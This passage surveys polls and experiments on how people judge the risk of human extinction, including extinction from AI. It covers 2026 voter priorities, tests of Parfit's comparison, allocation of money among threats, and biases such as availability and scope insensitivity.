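The clearest evidence that people can think extinction likely without making it a priority comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, in May and June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

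That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among all voters, 6% ranked AI highly. The numbers are rounded, but it seems that people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, though, because voters can care a lot about an issue they rank third or fourth.

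More people named AI in polls that let them choose many issues, taken just before the November midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an October poll of 1,119 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Among respondents, 85% named the economy as one of the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. These shares add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of the five. Some of the 35% were presumably thinking of AI's effect on jobs or electricity bills.

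Gallup asked registered voters that month how important each issue was to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest. According to EconoTimes, about 47% called the situation in Iran extremely important, and 30% said the same of data-center construction.

AI ranks low when people have to name issues themselves. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked adults to list up to five problems for the government to work on in the coming year. Immigration came first with 44%, and the rest of the top ten were issues such as the economy, health care, prices, housing and taxes. AI, nuclear war and pandemics didn't make the top ten, and the environment and climate narrowly missed it with 12%. Registered voters gave similar answers when they described the most important influences on their midterm vote, according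 to Ipsos' *Americans’ economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (2026). Over half mentioned the economy or high prices, and immigration came second with 28%.

The format of a survey question can greatly change the result. In February 2026, 2% of likely voters picked climate change as the issue that would matter most to their vote, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026). But when people could tick every issue they considered in voting, 43.7% included climate and the environment, according to Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026*. A fixed list of answers can also exclude an issue entirely. AI wasn't among the eight issues that voters could choose from in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026).

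People in Congress have noticed how low AI ranks among voters' concerns. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centers, while 93% included the cost of living. The survey predates the events of the summer, and the October figure of 35% suggests that the staff's view may now be out of date.

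### Other dangers and other countries

Nuclear war has topped most lists of feared causes of extinction for at least a decade, and AI has usually ranked well below it. The table compares three ways of asking about these fears. The first column comes from YouGov's American survey of April 2023, the second mostly from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 Americans, and the third from *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024).

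| Possible cause of extinction | Americans at least somewhat concerned, 2023 | Americans who chose it among the three likeliest, 2025 | Britons who named it unprompted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% | 37% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% | 58% |
| AI | 46% | 9% to 16% | 9% |

The range for AI in 2025 covers all nine countries in YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. In each country, more people chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction than any other option, with between 53% and 65% choosing it. Americans, Australians, Britons and Canadians were more negative about AI in general than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, but no more than about one in six people in any country chose AI as a likely cause of extinction.

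Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to end humanity in the next hundred years. They offered no list, because a list can suggest answers. Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 17% who had picked it from a YouGov list in 2023. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people find the danger plausible only once somebody mentions it, and that others think of it but fear looking silly. Tegmark's worry about the "absurdity heuristic" would fit the second group. More people named climate change without a list (58%) than picked it from YouGov's (38%), partly because nearly everyone in the newer survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two.

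Most of these surveys cover rich Western countries. *Existential threats*, published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, is an exception. It polled 10,659 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States in August 2024, and reports that 76% considered climate change a significant threat, 71% pandemics and 60% AI. The figure for climate change was lower among Americans, at 62%. It also reports that 58% saw nuclear weapons as a source of insecurity and 69% supported total disarmament. A threat can be significant without endangering the species, so these figures show only that concern about large dangers extends well beyond the West.

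### Why concern is high and priority low

Telling a pollster that you are worried commits you to nothing, and some of the answers are plainly not considered judgments. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, yet hardly anyone chose aliens in Britain in 2016, when people had to pick from a list. The American answers were also inconsistent, since 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race but only 43% were concerned about it ending at all. At least 23% of the sample must therefore have expressed the first concern without the second.

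The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because people may use it to mean that extinction would be terrible rather than that they expect it. An earlier American survey by Elsey and Moss's organization, Rethink Priorities, found that the median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was about 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who says 1% can sincerely be concerned, and judging by what people pay for their own safety, they should be. But they might reasonably rank AI below the price of food. How easy it is to express concern in a survey explains part of the pattern, but not The Argument's result, because the voters it surveyed had called extinction likely.

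Leading wording had little measurable effect when YouGov asked three randomly chosen groups about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no argument for either side, 61% with the technology leaders' warning, and 60% with both the warning and the critics' reply. Each group had only about 330 people, so the test could have missed a difference of several points, but not a very large one. Answers to some other questions are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute (2025), Tegmark's own organization, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", but someone who fully expects proper safeguards could agree with that.

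A more important problem is that people often compare a lenient question about concern with a strict one about priority. Quinnipiac's 73% and The Argument's 6% make the public look inconsistent because the first figure includes people who were only "somewhat concerned", while the second counts only those who ranked the issue in their top two. The gap almost disappears if we compare the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. That match is partly luck, because the questions and respondents differed and the 35% covers every worry about AI. The economy was still 50 points ahead of AI.

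People probably give extinction a lower priority partly because it seems distant. Far fewer Americans expected it within ten years than within a thousand, and few election issues can wait that long. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger from AI stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. The Quinnipiac poll supports this view, since 72% opposed building a data center in their community, even though a building they can see and hear is a much less serious danger than extinction. But personal experience doesn't keep an issue near the top for long. Almost everyone lived through Covid-19, yet within six years pandemics were missing from AP-NORC's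 top ten. In The Elders' survey, 68% thought the lessons of Covid-19 had prepared the world for the next pandemic, which would justify less concern if it were true.

People see several remedies for AI and like most of them, so if they ignore the issue, it is probably not because they see no remedy. But they may not see how their vote would bring one about. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, and an issue on which both parties' voters agree gives few people a reason to prefer one candidate. Many voters also had other reasons for their choice. In July, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026), 42% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 22% as a vote for him. Lack of a remedy may better explain why nuclear war ranks low, since voters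 cannot disarm Russia.

Household costs are the most obvious competitor to AI for voters' attention. *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms* (Butler, 2026) reports that, in the Pew survey of 3,554 adults, most voters wanted to hear candidates talk about economic issues, particularly prices. When people may choose only two issues, they can use both choices on the economy and the cost of living, so AI's low ranking reflects the limit as much as people's views of AI. The limit would explain why AI did so much better in October, when people could name more issues, though the events of the summer could explain that too. Money isn't the only thing that makes an issue urgent, since the Iran war also came far ahead of AI, although the war had raised the price of gas.

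Immediacy and the limit on how many issues people can choose seem to account for most of the pattern, but no poll has properly separated their effects. A pollster would have to ask the same people when they expect a catastrophe, what they think the government could do about it, and how they rank it, then vary the number of issues they may choose. Psychologists have also proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry. Rankings can't test this because respondents have to leave issues out whether or not they have reached that limit.

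### Whether a low rank means neglect

A low rank need not mean that people want the government to do little. Hardly anyone would list airliner certification among the country's top problems, but voters expect regulators to do it well and would be angry if they stopped. Many people may likewise want independent safety standards for AI, but want someone else to handle them while they deal with more immediate concerns such as rent. But AI has no comparable regulator yet, so someone first has to persuade a legislature to create one.

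Engagious's research suggests that this persuasion need not depend on fear of extinction. People supported the six policies in its first round of tests whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A politician could therefore win support for safety rules by talking about fraud or privacy. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Engagious's finding also suggests that support for AI regulation does not prove that the public shares Tegmark's fears.

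None of these polls includes a question about what people would give up. The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" mentions a drawback but not its size or who would bear it, and a person who agrees might change their mind if the delay meant a later cancer drug or a smaller pension. The polls also can't show how large the danger is, because neither the 17% of Americans who think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity nor the 79% of Britons who thought an extinction event unlikely have special knowledge of these risks.

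It is also too early to know whether the concern of 2026 will last. Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, and most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time. Liberals' concern about AI ending humanity has risen 19 points in three years, but it could fall if a few years pass without a disaster or if the next president belongs to the other party.

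## Experiments on how people judge human extinction

Polls can show that people worry about extinction without making it a priority, but they reveal little about why people answer as they do. Experiments can reveal more. Researchers change one detail of a question for a randomly chosen group, so any difference in the answers comes from that detail or from chance. Hardly anyone had run such experiments on human extinction before 2019.

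### Parfit's comparison

Parfit guessed that most people would think the first 99% of deaths in a nuclear war made a greater difference than the last 1%. Philosophers quoted this guess for decades without testing it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested it in a series of experiments with 2,507 people.

They changed Parfit's wording slightly, replacing the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace sounds pleasant in itself. They also lowered the death toll in the middle case from 99% to 80%, to make it easier to believe that humanity could recover. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and total death last then said whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% dead to everyone dead, or the reverse.

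Going from nobody dead to 80% dead involves four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%, so anyone who thinks the last 20% makes the greater difference must, like Parfit, give humanity's future a lot of weight. Schubert and colleagues say such a person finds extinction "uniquely bad". Of the 257 British participants who saw the plain version of the question, 213 ranked the outcomes as expected. Parfit had guessed that most people would not find extinction uniquely bad, and only 23% of those 213 did.

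The other 77% still cared about extinction. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and participants rated the need to prevent it at an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated funding for prevention as more important than funding for areas such as education and health care, with an average of 5.4 where 4 meant equally important. These answers are hard to reconcile with the polls in which hardly anyone names an extinction-level threat among the country's main problems. The most likely explanation is that the questionnaire was about extinction and that respondents could put prevention ahead of health care without anyone losing health care as a result.

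### What changes people's answers

Other participants saw altered versions of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. The last column covers a small group who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
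|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| A wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra and sterility versions test whether sympathy for the victims keeps people focused on the immediate deaths. Schubert and colleagues assumed that people feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and they chose zebras because losing them would hardly affect human life. In the sterility version, nobody is killed but humanity still dies out. In Britain both versions roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Among Americans the sterility version had a smaller effect that could be due to chance,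 so the main American evidence comes from the zebra version. That evidence is not ideal, because people are used to thinking of wild animals as species. Conservation campaigns, for example, usually ask the public to save the rhino as a species rather than a particular rhino.

The reminder tests whether people overlook the future. Participants read that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. They could have worked this out themselves, yet in both countries reading it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often fail to consider the long-term consequences. But half of the Britons and three-fifths of the Americans who had just read the reminder still thought the step to 80% dead was worse than the step from there to extinction. Many of them may believe,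 as plenty of philosophers do, that people who never come to exist lose nothing, in which case they weren't overlooking anything.

In the most effective version, a surviving humanity lives for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. People don't normally expect this, since participants in the preliminary study thought the future would be only about as good as the present. The large effect suggests that people care about the quality of the future as well as its length. However, this version also said that humanity would recover fully from the loss of 80% of its population, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some readers of the plain version may have doubted that the surviving fifth would ever rebuild, and a promise of recovery would change their answer even without a happy future.

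Leaving out the people who gave an unexpected ranking could have distorted the results, because more of them had seen the reminder than the plain version, but it made little difference. With everyone included, 19% of the British participants who saw the plain version found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 39% of those who saw the reminder.

Schubert and colleagues also tested whether participants stop to check their first answer to a puzzle. Those who did better were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which might mean that careful thought favors Parfit's view. The effect was small. The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.6 for Britain, but this looks like a misprint for 1.16, the value the accompanying coefficient implies.

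### Whether this explains neglect

Schubert and colleagues suggest that their finding could partly explain why the world spends so little on existential risk. People devoted to reducing the risk gave very different answers from everyone else, which is consistent with this explanation. But they may have learned to see extinction as uniquely bad from reading Parfit after they joined the cause.

The problem with this explanation is that a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity would also be the worst event in history. Someone who thinks it nearly as bad as extinction still has good reason to fund vaccines and arms control, which guard against both. A voter could therefore reject Parfit's view and still support Shulman and Thornley's program. Parfit's view matters more to those who think preventing extinction deserves far more money than preventing any other disaster, and the experiments show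 that most people won't agree with them without a lot of prompting.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five later studies that asked 2,147 people in the United States and China more directly about priorities. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved much greater resources, but they saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. People thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention should be the highest priority.

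Anyone who counts future generations will find a 30% threshold far too high. It is easier to defend if only people now alive count, because most of them will die of something else first. Heart disease alone kills about one in five Americans. The high threshold therefore fits Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people judge extinction mainly by the deaths it would cause.

The two sets of studies seem to disagree about how easily people change their minds. In a summary of the 2019 experiments, also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) calls people's judgments relatively unstable and suggests that most of them had never thought much about the question. Coleman and colleagues found that giving people reasons hardly changed how they ranked extinction against other issues. Both findings can be true, because few people have a settled opinion on whether the first 80%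 of deaths is worse than the last 20%, but most know roughly how much they care about health care and schools. They have to weigh any new thought about extinction against those concerns.

People also seem to value humanity's survival for its own sake. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, describes a study in which people preferred a longer future with fewer people alive at once, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more. The question included no mass death to distract people from the length of the future.

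### Dividing money among several threats

If several independent threats could each end humanity, its chance of surviving them all is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) show in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* that, surprisingly, a small improvement in the chance of surviving one threat can therefore help more than a large improvement in the chance of surviving another. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% doubles the overall chance to 3.2%, but raising the 4% to just 9% increases it to 3.6%.

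The advice would be different for two diseases that threatened separate groups of the same size, because the forty-point gain would then save eight times as many people. But surviving one existential threat is worthless if another kills everyone.

To find the best way to spend a fixed budget, let *s* be the chance of surviving a threat with no extra spending, and let *a* be the amount by which the whole budget would raise that chance. Elga and colleagues assume that every dollar spent on a threat has the same effect, so a share *v* of the budget raises the chance of survival to *s* + *av*. The planner wants to make this product as large as possible:

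(*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × … × (*s*ₙ + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ)

The next dollar does the most good where it raises the chance of survival by the largest proportion, which is where (*s* + *av*)/*a* is smallest. The planner should start with the threat that has the lowest ratio and fund it until its ratio matches the next lowest. The planner should then fund those two equally until they match a third, and so on until the money runs out. Any threat whose ratio is still higher gets nothing.

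The same rule can be written as a formula. Let *c* = *s*/*a* be each threat's ratio before any spending. If the *k* threats with the lowest ratios receive money, then threat *i* among them should get

*v*ᵢ = 1/*k* + (*c̄* − *c*ᵢ)

where *c̄* is the average ratio of those *k* threats. Each funded threat gets an equal share of the budget, plus something extra if its ratio is below average or minus something if it is above. The right *k* is the largest number for which all the shares come out positive. Here is an example with three invented threats.

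| Threat | Chance of surviving it now | Chance if it got the whole budget | Ratio *c* | Best share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 0.5 | 75% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| C | 60% | 90% | 2 | 0% |

Money is equally effective against A and B, but A should get three times as much because humanity is less likely to survive it. The chance of surviving all three is 15% with the best split, 12.4% with an even split, and 4.8% with no spending.

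Elga and colleagues call the ratio *c* a risk's "complacency", but the term doesn't describe anyone's attitude. A high value means that a planner can reasonably leave the threat alone, either because humanity will probably survive it anyway or because spending money on it would do little. Tegmark's complaint is about people who ignore threats that they shouldn't.

### What participants did with the budget

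Elga and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that they ran an organization for reducing existential risk. In each of six problems, participants divided $100 million among three threats. They saw the chance of each disaster and how much the money would reduce it. The first experiment used the answers of 783 people who finished and passed a check that they were following instructions.

Participants sensibly gave more to threats that money could do a lot about. But they gave too little extra to the threats humanity was least likely to survive, and they spread the budget too evenly. On an index from 0 (one threat gets everything) to 1.10 (all three get the same), the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Participants probably divided the money less evenly than this suggests, because the paper seems to have calculated the index from the average allocation in each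 problem. If half the participants gave everything to one threat and half gave everything to another, the average would be an even split between the two, even though no participant split the money.

People's responses to the numbers are better evidence. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the choices. People gave the existing chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight that the best allocations required, and the effect of money about four-fifths of the required weight.

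A second experiment, with 1,289 other people, described the problem in terms of chances of survival instead of chances of disaster, to make it easier. Some participants were also told how many times greater each chance would become if that threat got the whole budget, which is almost the same as giving them the ratio. Their allocations were no better. Of those given the extra figure, 59% failed the check, compared with about a third of the others.

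The mistake matters a lot when survival is unlikely, as in many of the invented problems. It would matter much less with Ord's estimates, which imply about a 90% chance of surviving AI this century and a 97% chance of surviving engineered pandemics. At those levels, removing one percentage point of the AI risk is worth only about 7% more than removing a point of the pandemic risk. A planner could nearly ignore multiplication and ask where the money removes the most risk, which the participants did fairly well. Each extra dollar also tends to achieve less in real life, which favors a more even split, but Elga and colleagues left this out. Spreading money around may therefore serve people better in real life than it did in the experiment. Because the budget was fixed, the results can't show whether people would set aside too little in the first place.

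### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes their view. In a newspaper essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues more broadly that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety", and that adding exotic dangers to the list makes nuclear war and climate change seem less urgent.

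Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would all have the same style. Everyone then rated the dangers and benefits of AI.

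People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't become less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the February experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms.

One result pointed the other way. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many, a few will seem to be confirmed by chance. After a correction for this, the drop just missed the usual standard of significance. It also didn't appear in the larger June experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

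These experiments are good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. They are weaker evidence on whether fear of AI crowds out fear of nuclear war. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments also leave open what happens in institutions. A person can rate every danger highly, but a legislature has limited time for hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Time spent on runaway AI therefore leaves less for deepfakes, unless the same law deals with both.

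### Whether warnings persuade

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard University by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event.

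The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, if companies went on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges and the figures are based on the midpoints, so a small shift in answers can move the median a lot. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

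Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The experts may have heard the arguments already, or they may have given more weight to Kestin's objections, but ten people are too few to tell.

This audience was unusual. It put the risk at 50% before Soares spoke, while the median answer from AI researchers to a similar question was 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend a talk with that title are easier to persuade than most, and some may have raised their estimates to be polite. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether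 the change lasted a week. The survey shows that an hour of argument can persuade some interested newcomers, but it is weak evidence about the general public.

Advocates have collected similar but weaker evidence. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. Asking people whether something has just changed their minds encourages them to say yes.

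*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize people, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that want stronger AI policy, and they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

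They suggest that people dismiss the message to defend themselves against reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. These explanations come mostly from research on other subjects, and a test of which message works best can't show which explanation is right. Some people may have been unmoved simply because they thought extinction was unlikely.

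If the explanation from experience is right, Tegmark may have been wrong to hope that a film could do for AI what *The Day After* did for nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues think that film worked because its audience knew about Hiroshima and many viewers remembered bombed cities, whereas no comparable AI disaster has happened yet.

### Pinker's fear of fatalism

Pinker thinks the greatest danger of alarm is that people who believe humanity is doomed will stop trying to save it. He asks why anyone would give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons if the end is coming anyway. He illustrates this fatalism with a line from a 2016 *New York Times* article, that a reasonable person should "conclude that humanity is screwed". After a critic objected to his use of the line, Pinker (2019) explained in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment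 Now* that he had meant only to introduce the topic of fatalism.

His evidence is the four-country survey that Randle and Eckersley (2015) describe in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*. He correctly reports that, among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looks grim and so "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". But he leaves out how the other respondents answered and what else this group agreed with.

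| Statement | Way of life likely to end | Way of life unlikely to end | Extinction likely | Extinction unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future is grim, so we must look after our own | 52% | 42% | 60% | 44% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 79% | 77% | 77% | 78% |

"Likely" here means a chance of at least 50% within a hundred years. Pessimists were more inclined to look after their own, as Pinker feared, but they were just as willing as others to say that society must change. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference, because people who expect a catastrophe will agree that the future looks grim, whatever they think should follow from it. People can also prepare to protect their own families while supporting public measures such as arms control.

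A newer project, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive...*, surveyed 1,409 people after six pilot studies and suggests that fatalism depends on what people think will cause the end. IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* reports that 28.9% expected the world to end in their lifetime. According to the University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, those who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action to prevent it. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. Warnings about AI or engineered viruses describe dangers caused by human choices, so on this evidence they should encourage action more than resignation.

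The "extreme action" in that survey should also worry Pinker because he warns that false alarms can themselves cause disasters. According to IFLScience, the action consisted of spending 10% of US GDP on a risk, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. Pinker argues that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union drove the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of 2003. Both were fears of what an enemy might do with a weapon, so they are poor parallels for an asteroid but good ones for AI, where the fear that a rival will build it first is a reason to hurry.

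All the evidence on fatalism so far comes from comparing people who were already gloomy with people who weren't. These groups may also differ in religion, income or temperament, any of which could affect whether they act. The Harvard survey at least questioned the same people before and after a warning talk. The share who strongly agreed that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, the opposite of what one would expect if the talk had made them give up. But agreeing with a statement takes no effort. A proper test would give a frightening message to a random half of a large group, add a remedy for some of them, and count who writes to a legislator a month later. The Oregon Research Institute (ORI) began a project in May 2025 that includes experiments on warnings with nationally representative samples. ORI's *The End of the World* describes the existing research as "scanty".

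For now, Pinker's claim that alarm paralyzes people has little support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that most people ignored a warning. That makes the warning a waste of effort, but it doesn't leave people in despair.

### From online participants to societies

Most of these experiments recruited participants through websites such as Prolific, which pay people a few dollars to answer questions. These participants aren't representative of any country. In Schubert and colleagues' main British study, 35% were women and the average age was 37, so the study doesn't show that 23% of Britons find extinction uniquely bad. The differences between versions of a question are more trustworthy, because participants were randomly assigned to versions, and the effects of the reminder and of describing a wonderful future appeared in both Britain and the United States.

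Nothing was at stake for the participants, either. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* addresses this by making "extinction" cost participants money. They played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing everything they had won and being shut out of the rest of the game. Spending two pence halved the risk for that round. If the three levels came up equally often, a player who never paid would have had less than one chance in 400 of reaching the end. Participants paid too much to reduce the small risks and too little to reduce the larger ones, and went "extinct" more often than they would have with the best strategy. This resembles the even spreading that Elga and colleagues found, which suggests that the habit isn't just a result of careless answers to hypothetical problems, although losing a bonus is far less serious than human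 extinction.

It is harder to generalize from individuals to governments. Elga and colleagues tested members of the public and want to see the work repeated with policymakers. Finance ministries have analysts who can quickly calculate the best split among three threats, so the participants' errors may not carry over to national budgets. Voters' attitudes matter more for whether a government spends anything at all, and the experiments give little support to the idea that people don't care. Participants wanted extinction prevented and said they were willing to see much more money spent on this, but none of them had to choose which taxes to raise.

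## Experiments on how people judge rare and very large dangers

Experiments on extinction itself are recent, so most explanations of why people neglect it come from older research on smaller matters such as floods, oil spills and smoke in a waiting room. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, gathered much of this research in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 collection. The chapter describes about ten common errors of judgment and argues that people who think about human extinction will make them too. Yudkowsky ran no experiments himself, and he wrote that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed yet.

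Other writers tend to omit that caveat. Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, a summary of a 2019 book by the journalist Bryan Walsh, presents several of the same errors as known causes of the neglect. They may well be causes, but an error that people make about birds or floods could disappear, or even reverse, when the danger is human extinction.

### The availability heuristic

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether R is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most people said the first, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter, but the third is correct. The experiment demonstrated the availability heuristic, the reliance on examples that come easily to mind.

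In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various things kill. As Yudkowsky reports, people greatly overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents and disease killed equally many people, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study counted the deaths that two newspapers reported and found that people's errors closely tracked the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

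Later research has been mixed. When Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer repeated the letter task in German with a wider choice of letters in 1998, availability predicted the answers poorly. People who are unsure of a number tend to guess something in the middle, which can also explain why the death estimates were too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. But a 2012 study by Thorsten Pachur, Hertwig and Florian Steinmann found that when people judged which of two risks killed more people, they relied largely on recalling deaths among people they knew.

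Humans have never gone extinct, so people have no example to recall, and the heuristic seems to predict that they will think extinction very unlikely. Yudkowsky adds that people who live on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. If people do the same with catastrophes in general, the worst they expect is something like the Second World War, which killed about 60 million people.

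People don't seem to think extinction is very unlikely. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' studies gave it about the same chance this century as the experts in the forecasting tournament did. Films may be part of the reason, since they supply vivid images of something that has never happened. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical cases. But in most disaster films somebody saves the world at the last minute, so a person who has seen many of them can imagine surviving the danger as easily as the danger itself.

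Films may also do less than Tegmark hoped. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* in 1983, but a survey taken around the broadcast found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy. Chatham House's *Reducing nuclear weapons risk* (2023) nevertheless concludes that film and other visual reminders can increase public and political engagement with nuclear weapons.

### Scope insensitivity

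Concern and willingness to pay often rise far more slowly than the number of lives at stake, a tendency called scope insensitivity. The standard example is a 1991 survey of about 1,200 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. They read that waterfowl were drowning in ponds of waste oil and said how much they would pay in higher prices to cover the ponds with nets. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000.

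| Birds saved | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

People offered only 10% more money for a hundred times as many birds. Answers varied so much within each group that the survey could have missed a difference of about $30 between groups, but nothing close to a hundredfold one. Kahneman and colleagues think that readers picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, whatever the number of birds, and answer based largely on how this image makes them feel.

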